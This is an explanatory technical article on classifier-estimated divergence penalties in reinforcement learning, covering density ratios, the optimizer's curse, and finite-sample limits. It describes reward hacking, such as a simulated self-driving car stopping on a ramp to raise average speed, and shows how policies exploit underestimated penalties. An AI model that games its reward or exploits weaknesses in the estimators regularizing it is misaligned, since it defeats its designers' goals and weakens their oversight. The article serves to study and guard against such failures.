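# Can optimized policies exploit the learned estimators meant to regularize them?

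## How a trained classifier becomes a divergence penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Designers can seldom write a reward that captures everything they care about, so they use an imperfect substitute, called a proxy reward. Under enough training pressure, a policy often finds behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on what the designers wanted. A common precaution is a divergence penalty. Developers pick a reference policy whose behaviour they already trust, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the trained policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's.

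For some systems, developers can compute the divergence penalty from known probabilities. For others, they train a second network, a classifier, to estimate it from samples. The policy then trains against the estimate, and wherever the estimate is too low, the policy can collect proxy reward without incurring the full penalty. Two other failures are easy to confuse with this one. The estimate may be accurate but unhelpful because the divergence does not separate good behaviour from bad. Or the classifier may distinguish the policy from the reference so easily that its output gives the policy no signal about how to improve.

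### Policies, occupancy and a car on a ramp

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The policy is the self-driving car's rule for speeding up and braking, and the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward is based on commute time. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, which is reasonable because higher speeds and shorter commutes go together under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed alone stops its car on the ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars, so average speed rises, while the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the true reward is lower than under the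 reference policy.

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the bad policy differs visibly from the reference in where it spends its time. The occupancy measure records exactly that. For a state s and an action a it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum, over time steps t, of γ^t whenever the car is in s and takes a at step t.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then the average reward over its occupancy measure. The penalty can also be an average over this distribution.

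### Divergences as averages over the density ratio

Write p(x) for the policy's occupancy at a point x (a state, or a state with an action) and q(x) for the reference's. The density ratio w = p/q gives how many times likelier the point is under the policy. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, give the general recipe for a divergence: take a convex function that is zero when the ratio is 1, apply it to the ratio everywhere, and average over the reference. Different functions give different divergences, and it is often handier to rewrite them as averages over the policy's own samples:

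- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of ln w over the policy's samples.
- Chi-squared divergence: the average of w − 1 over the policy's samples.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: half the average of ln(2w/(1 + w)) over the policy's samples, plus half the average of ln(2/(1 + w)) over the reference's.

All of these divergences are zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, KL and Jensen–Shannon are in nats. The divergences differ in how they treat points that the reference rarely visits. In terms of the log ratio d = ln w, the penalty at a point is d under KL and e^d − 1 under chi-squared, so a point that is a thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference has a penalty of about 7 under KL and 999 under chi-squared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693.

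The term d is negative at points the policy visits less often than the reference does, which looks odd for a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues add e^(−d) and subtract 1. This leaves the totals unchanged, because e^(−d) always averages 1 over the policy's samples if the two distributions cover the same points. KL becomes the average of d + e^(−d) − 1, and chi-squared the average of e^d + e^(−d) − 2. Both functions are zero at d = 0 and rise on either side, so each point now contributes a nonnegative amount.

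When the policy visits points that the reference never reaches, the reference density q is zero there and the ratio has no finite value. KL and chi-squared then become infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite. Xu and colleagues consider this problem easy to run into with high-dimensional data.

### When developers can compute the penalty, and when they must learn it

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Developers can run the same reply through the reference model, read off its probabilities, and sum the differences of the logarithms to get the exact log ratio for that reply. The average of this ratio over all possible replies is the sequence-level KL divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that it is intractable, so practical algorithms average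 over a sample of replies. In their experiments, configurations with biased gradients could make training unstable. These problems come from sampling and from how the gradient is derived, since the penalty is computed without a separate learned model.

Laidlaw and colleagues give two arguments for why token probabilities suffice here but not for the car. If the whole reply counts as one action, the only state is the prompt, which comes from a dataset that neither policy influences, so its probability cancels in the ratio. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures reduces to a discounted sum of KL divergences between next-token distributions.

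The car has neither advantage. Many different sequences of braking and accelerating, by the car and by other drivers, can leave it stopped at the same spot on the ramp, so computing how often the policy ends up there would mean summing over all of them. Developers could still compare the two policies' action probabilities at each visited state, which takes little computation, but a slight change in one decision can make a bad state much more likely later. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the same problem to arise for language models once developers train them as agents over many-turn conversations or with tools.

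A penalty must also be learned when the reference exists only as samples, because recordings of human behaviour and text from a proprietary model don't include probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written responses. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) does something similar with recorded teacher trajectories, learning a reward from observed robot features.

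In ordinary language-model training, even the exact KL penalty is optional. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without any KL term. Learned penalties matter most when the policy acts in an environment or when the reference is a set of examples.

### Why the best classifier's logit is the log ratio

A classifier can estimate the ratio of p to q directly, without estimating each density separately and then dividing. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) observes that the ratio is easier to estimate than the two densities, because they determine the ratio but cannot be recovered from it.

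Draw equal numbers of samples from the policy and the reference, and label each by its source. For every point x the classifier, or discriminator, produces one unbounded number, the logit d̂(x). The logistic function turns it into a probability that x came from the policy, D = 1/(1 + e^(−d̂)). Training minimizes the logistic loss:

L = average over policy samples of ln(1 + e^(−d̂)) + average over reference samples of ln(1 + e^(d̂)).

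The first logarithm equals −ln D and the second equals −ln(1 − D), so each is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label.

Now suppose the classifier is flexible enough to set its logit at every point independently. The loss then splits into separate problems, one per point, and the point x contributes

p ln(1 + e^(−d̂)) + q ln(1 + e^(d̂)).

The derivative of this with respect to d̂ is −p(1 − D) + qD. It vanishes when D = p/(p + q). The odds D/(1 − D) are then p/q, and since the logit is the logarithm of the odds,

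d̂(x) = ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The second derivative, (p + q)D(1 − D), is positive, so this is the minimum. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues derived the formula for D in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), which introduced the training of an image generator against a discriminator. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) that no other discriminator attains the same value. Unequal sample sizes do little harm, because they add the logarithm of the ratio between the two sample sizes to the logit, and developers can subtract this constant.

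Real classifiers have limited data and flexibility, so they do not reach the minimum. Nock, Menon and Ong (2016), in *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications*, show that if a classifier's probabilities are close to the right ones on average, the ratio derived from them is also close to the right one, in a matching measure of error. This guarantee covers only averages over the kind of points the classifier trained on, so the error at a rare point can still be large.

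Losses other than logistic loss also work. Xu and colleagues list a separate loss for each divergence, derived from its dual form, whose best solution is again a function of the ratio. They prefer p divided by the average of p and q, because it stays between 0 and 2 even where q is zero. This quantity equals twice the best classifier's probability D.

### What the loss measures

The same derivation gives a meaning to the loss itself. Put D = p/(p + q) back into L and write m for the half-and-half mixture (p + q)/2. Then D is half of p/m, and 1 − D is half of q/m. Each of the two averages therefore contributes ln 2 from the factor of one half, and what remains is a pair of KL divergences to the mixture:

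lowest L = 2 ln 2 − KL(p‖m) − KL(q‖m) = 2 ln 2 − 2 × Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Goodfellow and colleagues state this with the sign reversed, because their discriminator maximizes its objective. When the policy behaves exactly like the reference, the divergence is zero and the lowest loss is 2 ln 2, about 1.386. This is the chance level, since a classifier that always outputs one half has the same loss. When the two sources never overlap, the loss can fall to zero.

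A loss of 1.386 can therefore mean either that the policy and reference are identical or that the classifier has failed to learn a difference between them. Apart from sampling noise, any suboptimal classifier has a higher loss on fresh data than the formula gives, so a Jensen–Shannon estimate computed from that loss is too low. The reward usually uses the individual logits instead, and these can be too high or too low.

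### A two-state example

A simplified version of the traffic case has two states, "moving" and "stopped on the ramp". In this invented example, human drivers spend 10% of their time stopped and the current policy spends 50%. Every other quantity follows from these two numbers.

| State | Reference share q | Policy share p | Ratio p/q | Log ratio | Best classifier's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.556 | −0.588 | 0.357 |
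| Stopped | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.609 | 0.833 |

The last column comes from counting samples. With a thousand samples from each source, 600 in total show a stopped car, and 500 of those come from the policy, so the policy's share is 500/600 = 0.833. The log odds of that share are ln 5 = 1.609, which equals the log ratio.

The KL divergence is 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.511 nats. Chi-squared is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.556 − 1 = 1.78. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.102 nats, so the best classifier's loss is 1.386 − 0.204, or about 1.183. The ratio must average exactly 1 over the reference, which is a useful check on any estimate, and here 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use this fact in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

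### From logit to reward

With a logit in hand, developers replace the proxy reward R with an adjusted one:

R′(x) = R(x) − λ g(d̂(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and g depends on the divergence. For KL, g(d̂) is just d̂. The reason lies in the gradient. The penalty in the objective is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all points, and its derivative with respect to p is ln(p/q) + 1. The 1 is the same everywhere and drops out. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of chi-squared instead, and differentiating that gives g(d̂) = e^(d̂) divided by the square root of the current chi-squared estimate. An error of 1 in the logit thus shifts a KL penalty by λ, but multiplies or divides a chi-squared penalty by about 2.7.

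Training then repeats four steps, which occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, follows:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect samples from both.
2. Fit the classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Replace the reward on each of the policy's samples with the adjusted reward.
4. Update the policy to collect more adjusted reward, and start again.

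The repetition is necessary because each update changes p and therefore the correct log ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained image generators in the same alternating way, noted that the discriminator stays near its best solution only if the generator changes slowly enough.

In the two-state case, suppose the proxy reward is 3 for standing still and 2 for moving, with λ = 1 and a KL penalty. The adjusted rewards are 3 − 1.609 = 1.39 for stopped and 2 + 0.588 = 2.59 for moving, so the update makes the car move more. As it stops less, the penalty on stopping shrinks. If the car can divide its time freely, the process settles when both states have the same adjusted reward, with the car stopped about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it settles at 86%. The policy can therefore still depart from the reference, as far as the gain in proxy reward makes up for the penalty.

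### The classifier as the whole reward

The traffic example combines the classifier with another reward, but in imitation learning the classifier may provide the only reward. The policy's only task is then to produce behaviour that the classifier cannot distinguish from the reference, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. This is the adjusted reward with R set to zero. The policy receives −d̂, whose average over the policy's own samples is minus the KL divergence, so it does best by matching the reference exactly.

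Ye and colleagues apply this to text. They train a discriminator to separate student from teacher responses, and train the student alongside it, using the discriminator's score as the reward. On one automatic evaluation, a student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to GPT-5-Chat. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method and uses both kinds of penalty at once. The classifier's score, learned from the teacher's text, is the reward. A KL term also penalizes the student for diverging from a frozen reference model, and it needs no classifier because the developers have that model's probabilities.

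Their analysis also shows how much the logit depends on the samples used to train the classifier. If the teacher gives response type A 80% of the time and type B 20%, and the student does the reverse, the best classifier scores A above B by ln 16, or 2.77. If half of the student samples come instead from earlier versions of the student that produced A and B equally often, the gap falls to 2.01, even though the current student has not changed. Ma and colleagues deliberately include samples from earlier versions to stabilize the reward.

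A classifier's loss means different things in its two uses. In pure imitation, a loss that rises to 1.386, the chance level, indicates success if the classifier is competent. When the classifier is used alongside a proxy reward, the policy always has a reason to differ from the reference, so a loss at chance while the proxy reward rises is grounds for suspicion. However, the loss is not a sensitive measure of divergence. When the car in the two-state example settles at 23% of its time stopped, more than twice the human share, the best possible classifier still has a loss of 1.354.

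## Why optimization seeks out underestimated penalties

A policy trained on the adjusted reward can raise its score in two ways. It can find behaviour that earns more proxy reward relative to its divergence, which is what the developers intended, or behaviour whose divergence the classifier underestimates. Training reinforces both because both raise the adjusted reward.

### The selection inequality

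Write J(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, Δ(π) for its true divergence from the reference, and u(π) for the amount by which the classifier underestimates that divergence (negative if it overestimates). The developers would like to maximize

F(π) = J(π) − λΔ(π),

but the policy trains on

F̂(π) = J(π) − λ(Δ(π) − u(π)) = F(π) + λu(π).

Call F the exact objective. It still contains the proxy, so even a perfect classifier does not guarantee a good true reward.

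Let π* be the policy with the highest F, and let π̂ be a policy that training finds, with an estimated objective at least as high as that of π*. Writing out F̂(π̂) ≥ F̂(π*) and rearranging gives

λ(u(π̂) − u(π*)) ≥ F(π*) − F(π̂) ≥ 0.

So the classifier underestimates the trained policy's divergence by at least as much as it underestimates the best policy's. If the trained policy is worse on the exact objective, its extra underestimate must be large enough to offset the whole difference. An error that is the same for every policy does not affect which one is chosen.

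Under an exact KL penalty with λ = 1, the car on the ramp ended up stopped 23% of the time. If the classifier's log ratio for "stopped" is always 1 nat too low, that share rises to 45%. As it rises from 23% to 45%, the estimated objective increases from 2.39 to 2.49, while the exact objective falls from 2.16 to 2.04. The error at the stopped state stays the same, but the car spends more time there, so the underestimate of its overall divergence grows from 0.23 to 0.45 nats.

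### The optimizer's curse

This can happen even if the classifier has no systematic bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value get, on average, less value than they estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose 100 behaviours have the same proxy reward and the same true divergence, and λ is 1. The classifier's estimate of each divergence has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one nat. On average, the behaviour with the highest estimated objective will then appear about 2.5 units better than it is, entirely because its penalty is underestimated. The chance of an underestimate at least that large is about 1 in 160 for any one behaviour, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has one is 46%.

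The effect grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For a million options it is about 4.9 if the errors are normally distributed, and it would be higher if they had heavier tails. Ben-Haim proves the general result with the same selection inequality. Which option is truly best does not depend on the noise, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The chosen option's error is at least as favourable in every draw, so it averages zero or more.

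Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction to the paper raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, even though the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. A policy therefore has some protection early in training, when some behaviours are far better than others. Near the end, it is choosing among behaviours of almost equal value, so estimation errors can determine which one it picks.

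Shared errors also weaken the curse. If two equally good options are each as likely to look too good as too bad, independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one looks too good. If both always have the same error, the chance is 50%, and the winner is not overrated on average. A neural classifier's errors are usually similar at similar inputs, so a hundred similar behaviours give the policy fewer than a hundred independent chances to find one that looks too good. But an error shared across a whole region is easier to exploit, because the policy can settle anywhere in the region.

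### Noise and bias under optimization

If developers fix a policy before collecting the data used to estimate its divergence, random errors at the points it visits partly cancel. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why these errors stop cancelling once the policy depends on the data. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. One part of the learned policy's loss is the average estimation error along its path. That average would be zero if the policy and the errors were independent, but both come from the same dataset. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation".

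In the simplest example, the system chooses among actions with noisy rewards and estimates each action's expected reward by its sample average. The estimate has a standard error of 0.01 for an action tried 10,000 times and 1 for an action tried once. The system can therefore choose a worthless action just because the dataset contains so few trials of it.

With density ratios, behaviours that are rare in the reference play the role of the little-tried action. If 100 behaviours each make up 0.1% of the reference's time, each appears once on average in a sample of 1,000 reference points. But there is an 85% chance that at least one appears four or more times, and a classifier that fits these counts will underestimate that behaviour's log ratio by at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A policy spread evenly over all 100 would gain very little from this error, since together they appear about 100 times,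 give or take 10, but an optimized policy can concentrate on the overrepresented behaviour.

More samples would shrink that kind of error but would not remove systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) isolates systematic error in a small example. The outcome of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The mean squared error is only about 0.003, but the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the real one is zero. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't help, because with unlimited data it is the same line. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities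 in a world where no assignment could beat a random one, and a standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

Classifiers can be wrong in the same systematic way. Bastani and colleagues point out that regularization, usually used to prevent overfitting, pushes estimates towards zero where data are scarce. For a discriminator with a KL penalty, a logit of zero means no penalty. Regularization therefore tends to lower the penalty at unfamiliar points, where it should be high.

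A classifier may also be too simple to represent the difference between the policy's behaviour and human behaviour. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, a 2026 paper on adversarial imitation, describes a discriminator that compares chosen features, their squares and their pairwise products. When optimally trained, it does no better than chance if the averages of those quantities match, even if the behaviour differs in other ways. For example, if human speeds followed a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres per second and a standard deviation of 5, a car that alternated between 15 and 25 would match both the mean and the mean square. Given only speed, this kind of discriminator would assign a penalty of zero.

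### When the loss has a limit

Exploitation is bounded if the estimate is good for every policy that training can reach. Suppose u(π) lies between −ε and ε for all of them. Then the selection inequality gives

F(π*) − F(π̂) ≤ λ(u(π̂) − u(π*))
≤ λ(ε + ε) = 2λε.

If the penalty weight λ is 1 and the classifier's divergence estimates are off by at most ε = 0.1 nats, the trained policy is at most 0.2 units worse than the best one. The gap reaches 0.2 units only if the classifier underestimates the trained policy's divergence by ε and overestimates the best policy's by ε. Overestimating the divergence of other policies doesn't widen the gap.

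This asymmetry suggests erring on the side of a larger penalty. If developers know an error limit Γ(π) for each policy, they can add it to the estimated divergence so that the estimate is never too low. The term u(π̂) is then at most zero, and the loss is at most 2λΓ(π*). This maximum loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Jin and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for offline reinforcement learning. However, the error limit has to hold everywhere, including where there are no data, and developers have no general way to compute one for a neural classifier.

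Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, use a similar guarantee for a penalty on leaving the data. They assume that their learned log density has an error of at most a fixed amount at every point, and the loss they derive grows in proportion to λ times that amount. One of their experiments, which involved setting the level of a heart pump for simulated patients in cardiogenic shock, shows how strong that assumption is. In a test on real data and artificially shifted copies, the density models all came close to the best at telling the two apart. Yet during policy training the penalties from two of them stayed at zero, and the resulting policies kept patients less stable. Tumay and colleagues attribute this to penalties too weak to steer the policy away from unsafe actions.

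The guarantee is also easier to satisfy for KL than for chi-squared, because logit errors multiply the chi-squared penalty. If the logit is within 0.1 of the truth at every point the policy visits, the KL estimate is also within 0.1 of the truth. With the same logit error, the chi-squared estimate can be off by about 105 when the true divergence is 999.

### Why a small average error is not enough

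Guarantees for learned ratios usually limit an average error over the reference's samples, and the policy does not spend its time where the reference does. Let ŵ be the classifier's estimate of the density ratio w. Estimated chi-squared is the policy's average of ŵ − 1, so its error is the policy's average of ŵ − w. An average over the policy equals an average over the reference with each point weighted by w. Hence

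estimated χ² − true χ² = reference average of w(ŵ − w).

If ŵ differs from w by 0.01 on average over the reference, and the largest ratio is 1,000, the chi-squared estimate can be off by up to 10.

A single state can produce that gap. Suppose the policy spends 2% of its time in a state that the reference visits once in 50,000 steps, so the true ratio is 1,000. The classifier estimates the ratio as 500 there and is correct everywhere else. The average error over the reference is only 500/50,000 = 0.01, but the estimated chi-squared divergence is 9.96 when the true value is 19.96. Checking that the estimated ratio averages 1 over the reference would give 0.99, which few developers would worry about. The square root in ORPO's penalty reduces the error, giving an estimate of 3.16 when the true value is 4.47. KL is much less sensitive here, with an error of about 0.014 nats, although its error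 is also weighted by w.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this average kind for the classifier that ORPO and their own method use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

reference average of |ŵ − w| ≤ C × (c + √(ln(M/δ)/n))^(1/2).

Here n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, and C is a constant. M is the size of a finite set of ratio functions that approximates everything the classifier can represent, and c reflects how coarse that approximation is. When c is negligible, the error falls as n^(−1/4), so cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples.

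The proof assumes that the classifier can represent the true log ratio, that every ratio lies between two positive constants α and β, that the samples are independent, and that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss on those samples. The last assumption can fail badly in practice, as it did in the traffic simulator, where the loss of ORPO's original classifier stayed near chance. The limit β matters even more, because the theorem measures error over the reference, and turning it into a guarantee for the chi-squared penalty requires another factor of β.

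The constants are also very loose. With ratios between 0.1 and 10 and a million samples from each source, the formula in the proof gives an error bound above 60, although two ratios in that range can differ by at most 9.9. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so actual errors may be far smaller, and the theorem is more useful for its rate than for its numerical bound. The theorem also covers only the policy that supplied the samples. The next update uses the estimate to choose a different policy, and the theorem does not bound the error for that policy.

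### Where the errors lie

The classifier can get the ratio badly wrong at points that either source rarely visits, because errors there barely raise the logistic loss. Near the minimum of the loss, a small logit error at a point x raises it in proportion to its second derivative there, (p + q)D(1 − D), which equals pq/(p + q) and is smaller than both p and q. In the example above, putting the ratio at 500 instead of 1,000 halves the chi-squared estimate but raises the loss by about 0.000006, which is too little to see on a training curve.

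Changing the loss function shifts the errors in a learned density ratio rather than removing them, because giving some points extra weight can't make up for missing samples. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) compares several losses and notes that large ratios go with poor overlap between the two distributions, where learning the ratio is known to be harder. Most of the losses give less weight to a point as its ratio grows, but least squares weights all ratios equally. It generally performed poorly in one set of experiments, possibly because it overfitted the large ratios.

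The classifier's loss has no term for points that neither sample covers, so its logits there are extrapolated from the data. If the logit at such a point is too low, an update that shifts the policy toward it can increase proxy reward with almost no penalty. The policy's visits then become training samples, so the classifier may correct the error if it is retrained, but not if it is frozen.

### Sampled rewards and gradient attacks

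A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning receives one number for each behaviour it has tried. It does not receive the gradient of the estimator's output with respect to the estimator's input, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* points out about its own training method. Attacks that fool image classifiers with tiny changes to the input usually rely on this gradient. The attacker knows the classifier's weights, so it can compute how each input affects the output and shift all the inputs in the worst direction at once. An image generator trained against a discriminator gets this gradient too. The success of these attacks therefore doesn't show that a policy will find the same weaknesses.

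With many inputs, an attacker who has the gradient can do much more than one who searches at random. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and each input can change by up to 0.1. An attacker with the gradient can lower the logit by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. Changing each input up or down by 0.1 at random typically shifts the logit by only 0.1, and the best of a hundred random tries lowers it by about 0.25. The policy's search is closer to the random tries. The policy is also limited to inputs that its actions can bring about. Because the objective averages over all the policy's time, the policy has to return reliably to an input where the estimator is wrong to gain much from the error.

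Still, reinforcement learning builds on earlier attempts. Each update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely, and the next batch of samples explores around it. In Liu and colleagues' traffic experiments, training ran for 250 iterations of 40,000 samples, ten million in total. A policy can also move far from where it started, whereas a typical gradient attack searches only near an existing input. A classifier could therefore pass a test against small perturbations and still give far too low a penalty for a car parked on the ramp.

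## Bias and variance when policy and reference are far apart

A divergence penalty matters most when the policy has moved far from the reference, which is also when the density ratio is hardest to estimate. Samples from the two distributions hardly overlap, so a classifier can tell them apart without learning how much more likely a point is under one distribution than the other.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a single number x describes behaviour and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under both the reference and the policy. Its mean is 0 under the reference and 4 under the policy. The log ratio of policy to reference at x is then 4x − 8, which is zero at x = 2, halfway between the means.

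### Eight nats or nine million

The KL divergence is 8 nats, the average of the log ratio 4x − 8 over the policy's samples. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 4. If developers knew the log ratio exactly, they could estimate the KL divergence from a thousand policy samples with a standard error of only 0.13 nats.

The chi-squared divergence of the same pair is e^16 − 1, or about 8.9 million. Half of it comes from points above x = 8, which the policy reaches about once in 32,000 samples and the reference about once in 1.6 quadrillion. A thousand policy samples will usually contain no such point, and the estimate then depends on the few largest samples. A sample at 7.2 adds 1.1 million to the average, while one at 6.7 adds 0.15 million. Classifier errors matter just as much. If the classifier's slope is 3.6 instead of 4, with the same midpoint, the KL estimate falls by 10%, to 7.2 nats,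 but the chi-squared estimate falls by about 90% from the true value.

The KL and χ² divergences can be even further apart than this. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, notes that e^KL never exceeds χ² + 1 but can be arbitrarily far below it. In one of the paper's cases, the KL divergence is finite but the second moment of the ratio is infinite.

Small differences at each step can add up to a gap of this size. A policy that differs from the reference by one standard deviation at each of 16 independent steps has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats per step and 8 in total. Its chi-squared divergence is only 1.7 per step, but 1 + χ² multiplies across steps and again reaches 8.9 million. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how different sciences handle this growth. One way to avoid it is to use occupancy measures,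 which involve no product over whole trajectories, but the reference must still cover the states that the policy visits.

### The density chasm

At 8 nats, a classifier with plenty of data can still learn the right line. The best classifier labels 97.7% of samples correctly. A classifier with the same midpoint but a slope of 2 or 8 is equally accurate, although its KL estimate would be 4 or 16 nats. Only the logistic loss distinguishes them. It is 0.12 for the correct slope, 0.17 for a slope of 2 and 0.16 for a slope of 8. These differences shrink towards zero as the distributions move further apart.

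Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classification usually worked when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and often failed badly above that. To find the cause, they tested a case with one unknown parameter and two normal distributions. One, with a standard deviation of one millionth, stood in for the policy, and the other, with a standard deviation of 1, stood in for the reference. The classifier could represent the true ratio, and a grid search ruled out poor optimization. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, so sampling error alone could cause the failure. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

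The KL divergence in that case is only about 13 nats, so 20 is a rule of thumb rather than a safe limit. A reference sample lands within a millionth of zero about once in 1.25 million draws, so ten thousand samples contain almost no information about how rare such points are under the reference.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) examines the classifier's weights using two unit-variance normal distributions with means m and −m, for which the true log ratio is 2mx. The running example has m = 2 and is shifted by 2, so its true slope is 4. If every policy sample lies above some threshold c and every reference sample lies below it, a logit of s(x − c) has the right sign on every sample for any positive s. Doubling s then always lowers the loss, so no finite s minimizes it, and an optimizer left to run would push the slope towards infinity.

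In the running example, at least 39% of datasets with 20 samples from each source are separable in this way. With 1,000 samples from each, separation is practically impossible. But if the means were 9 apart, which gives a KL divergence of 40.5 nats, at least 93% of datasets with 10,000 samples from each source would be separable. Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed to avoid the problem grows exponentially in m².

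Some alternatives to logistic loss fail at smaller distances between policy and reference. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) analyses a loss derived from the KL divergence and proves that it has no finite minimum when the average features of one sample lie outside the range the other sample spans. Here the policy's average is close to 4, and in 97% of datasets with a thousand reference samples, no reference sample exceeds 4. The KL-based loss would then have no finite minimum, although logistic regression on the same data would have one.

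### What a finite sample can guarantee

A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem if developers want a guarantee. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that uses N reference samples to compute a high-confidence lower bound on the KL divergence, valid for every pair of distributions. They prove that this bound will almost always be below ln N, even if the method knows the policy's distribution exactly. At 99% confidence, the bound is below ln N at least 96% of the time.

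The proof replaces the reference q with a slightly contaminated one,

q̃ = (1 − 1/N)q + (1/N)p.

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, the ratio p/q̃ is at most N, and the KL divergence from p to q̃ is at most ln N. But N samples from q̃ have at least a 25% chance of containing no draw from p, and then they are distributed exactly like samples from q. A method that often reported more than ln N on data from q would therefore also do so too often on data from q̃, where it would be an overestimate.

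With a thousand reference samples, the limit is 6.9 nats, so no such method can certify the 8 nats of the running example. Certifying 8 nats would take at least 2,981 samples, and certifying 30 nats would take about 10 trillion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for the case where both distributions are known only from samples.

A penalty that never overstates the divergence must therefore understate large divergences, and a policy can exploit that error. Developers would rather have a guarantee that the penalty is never too low, but that is even harder to get. For example, the policy might visit a region that the reference visits once in a billion steps. If the reference never visited that region, the KL divergence would be infinite, but a thousand samples would not reveal the change.

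These limits apply to guarantees, and a particular estimate can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee and report realistic values from it. Developers who know something about the distributions, such as that both are normal, can also do far better.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found a related problem with variance. Their subject, mutual information, is the KL divergence between two variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Several estimators of it use a formula that holds for any KL divergence:

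KL ≥ policy average of f − ln(reference average of e^f),

with equality when f is the log ratio, so that e^f is the density ratio. Song and Ermon prove that the sample average of the true ratio over n reference samples has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. Even a perfect classifier therefore gives a noisy estimate.

In the running example with n = 1,000, the lower limit on the variance is 3. The actual variance is χ²/n, or about 8,900, so the standard deviation is 94 for a quantity whose true value is 1. This high variance also undermines the check that an estimated ratio should average 1 over the reference. In 97% of batches no reference sample exceeds 4, and the exact ratio averages only about 0.5 over those batches, so a developer who trusted the check would reject a perfect classifier.

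A KL penalty that averages the classifier's logits over the policy's samples avoids this variance, but it is no longer a lower bound on the divergence, and its accuracy depends entirely on the logits. Contrastive estimators, which score the true match against the other samples in a batch of n, also have low variance, but their estimates cannot exceed ln n. Song and Ermon's estimator clips the ratio, which reduces variance but adds bias.

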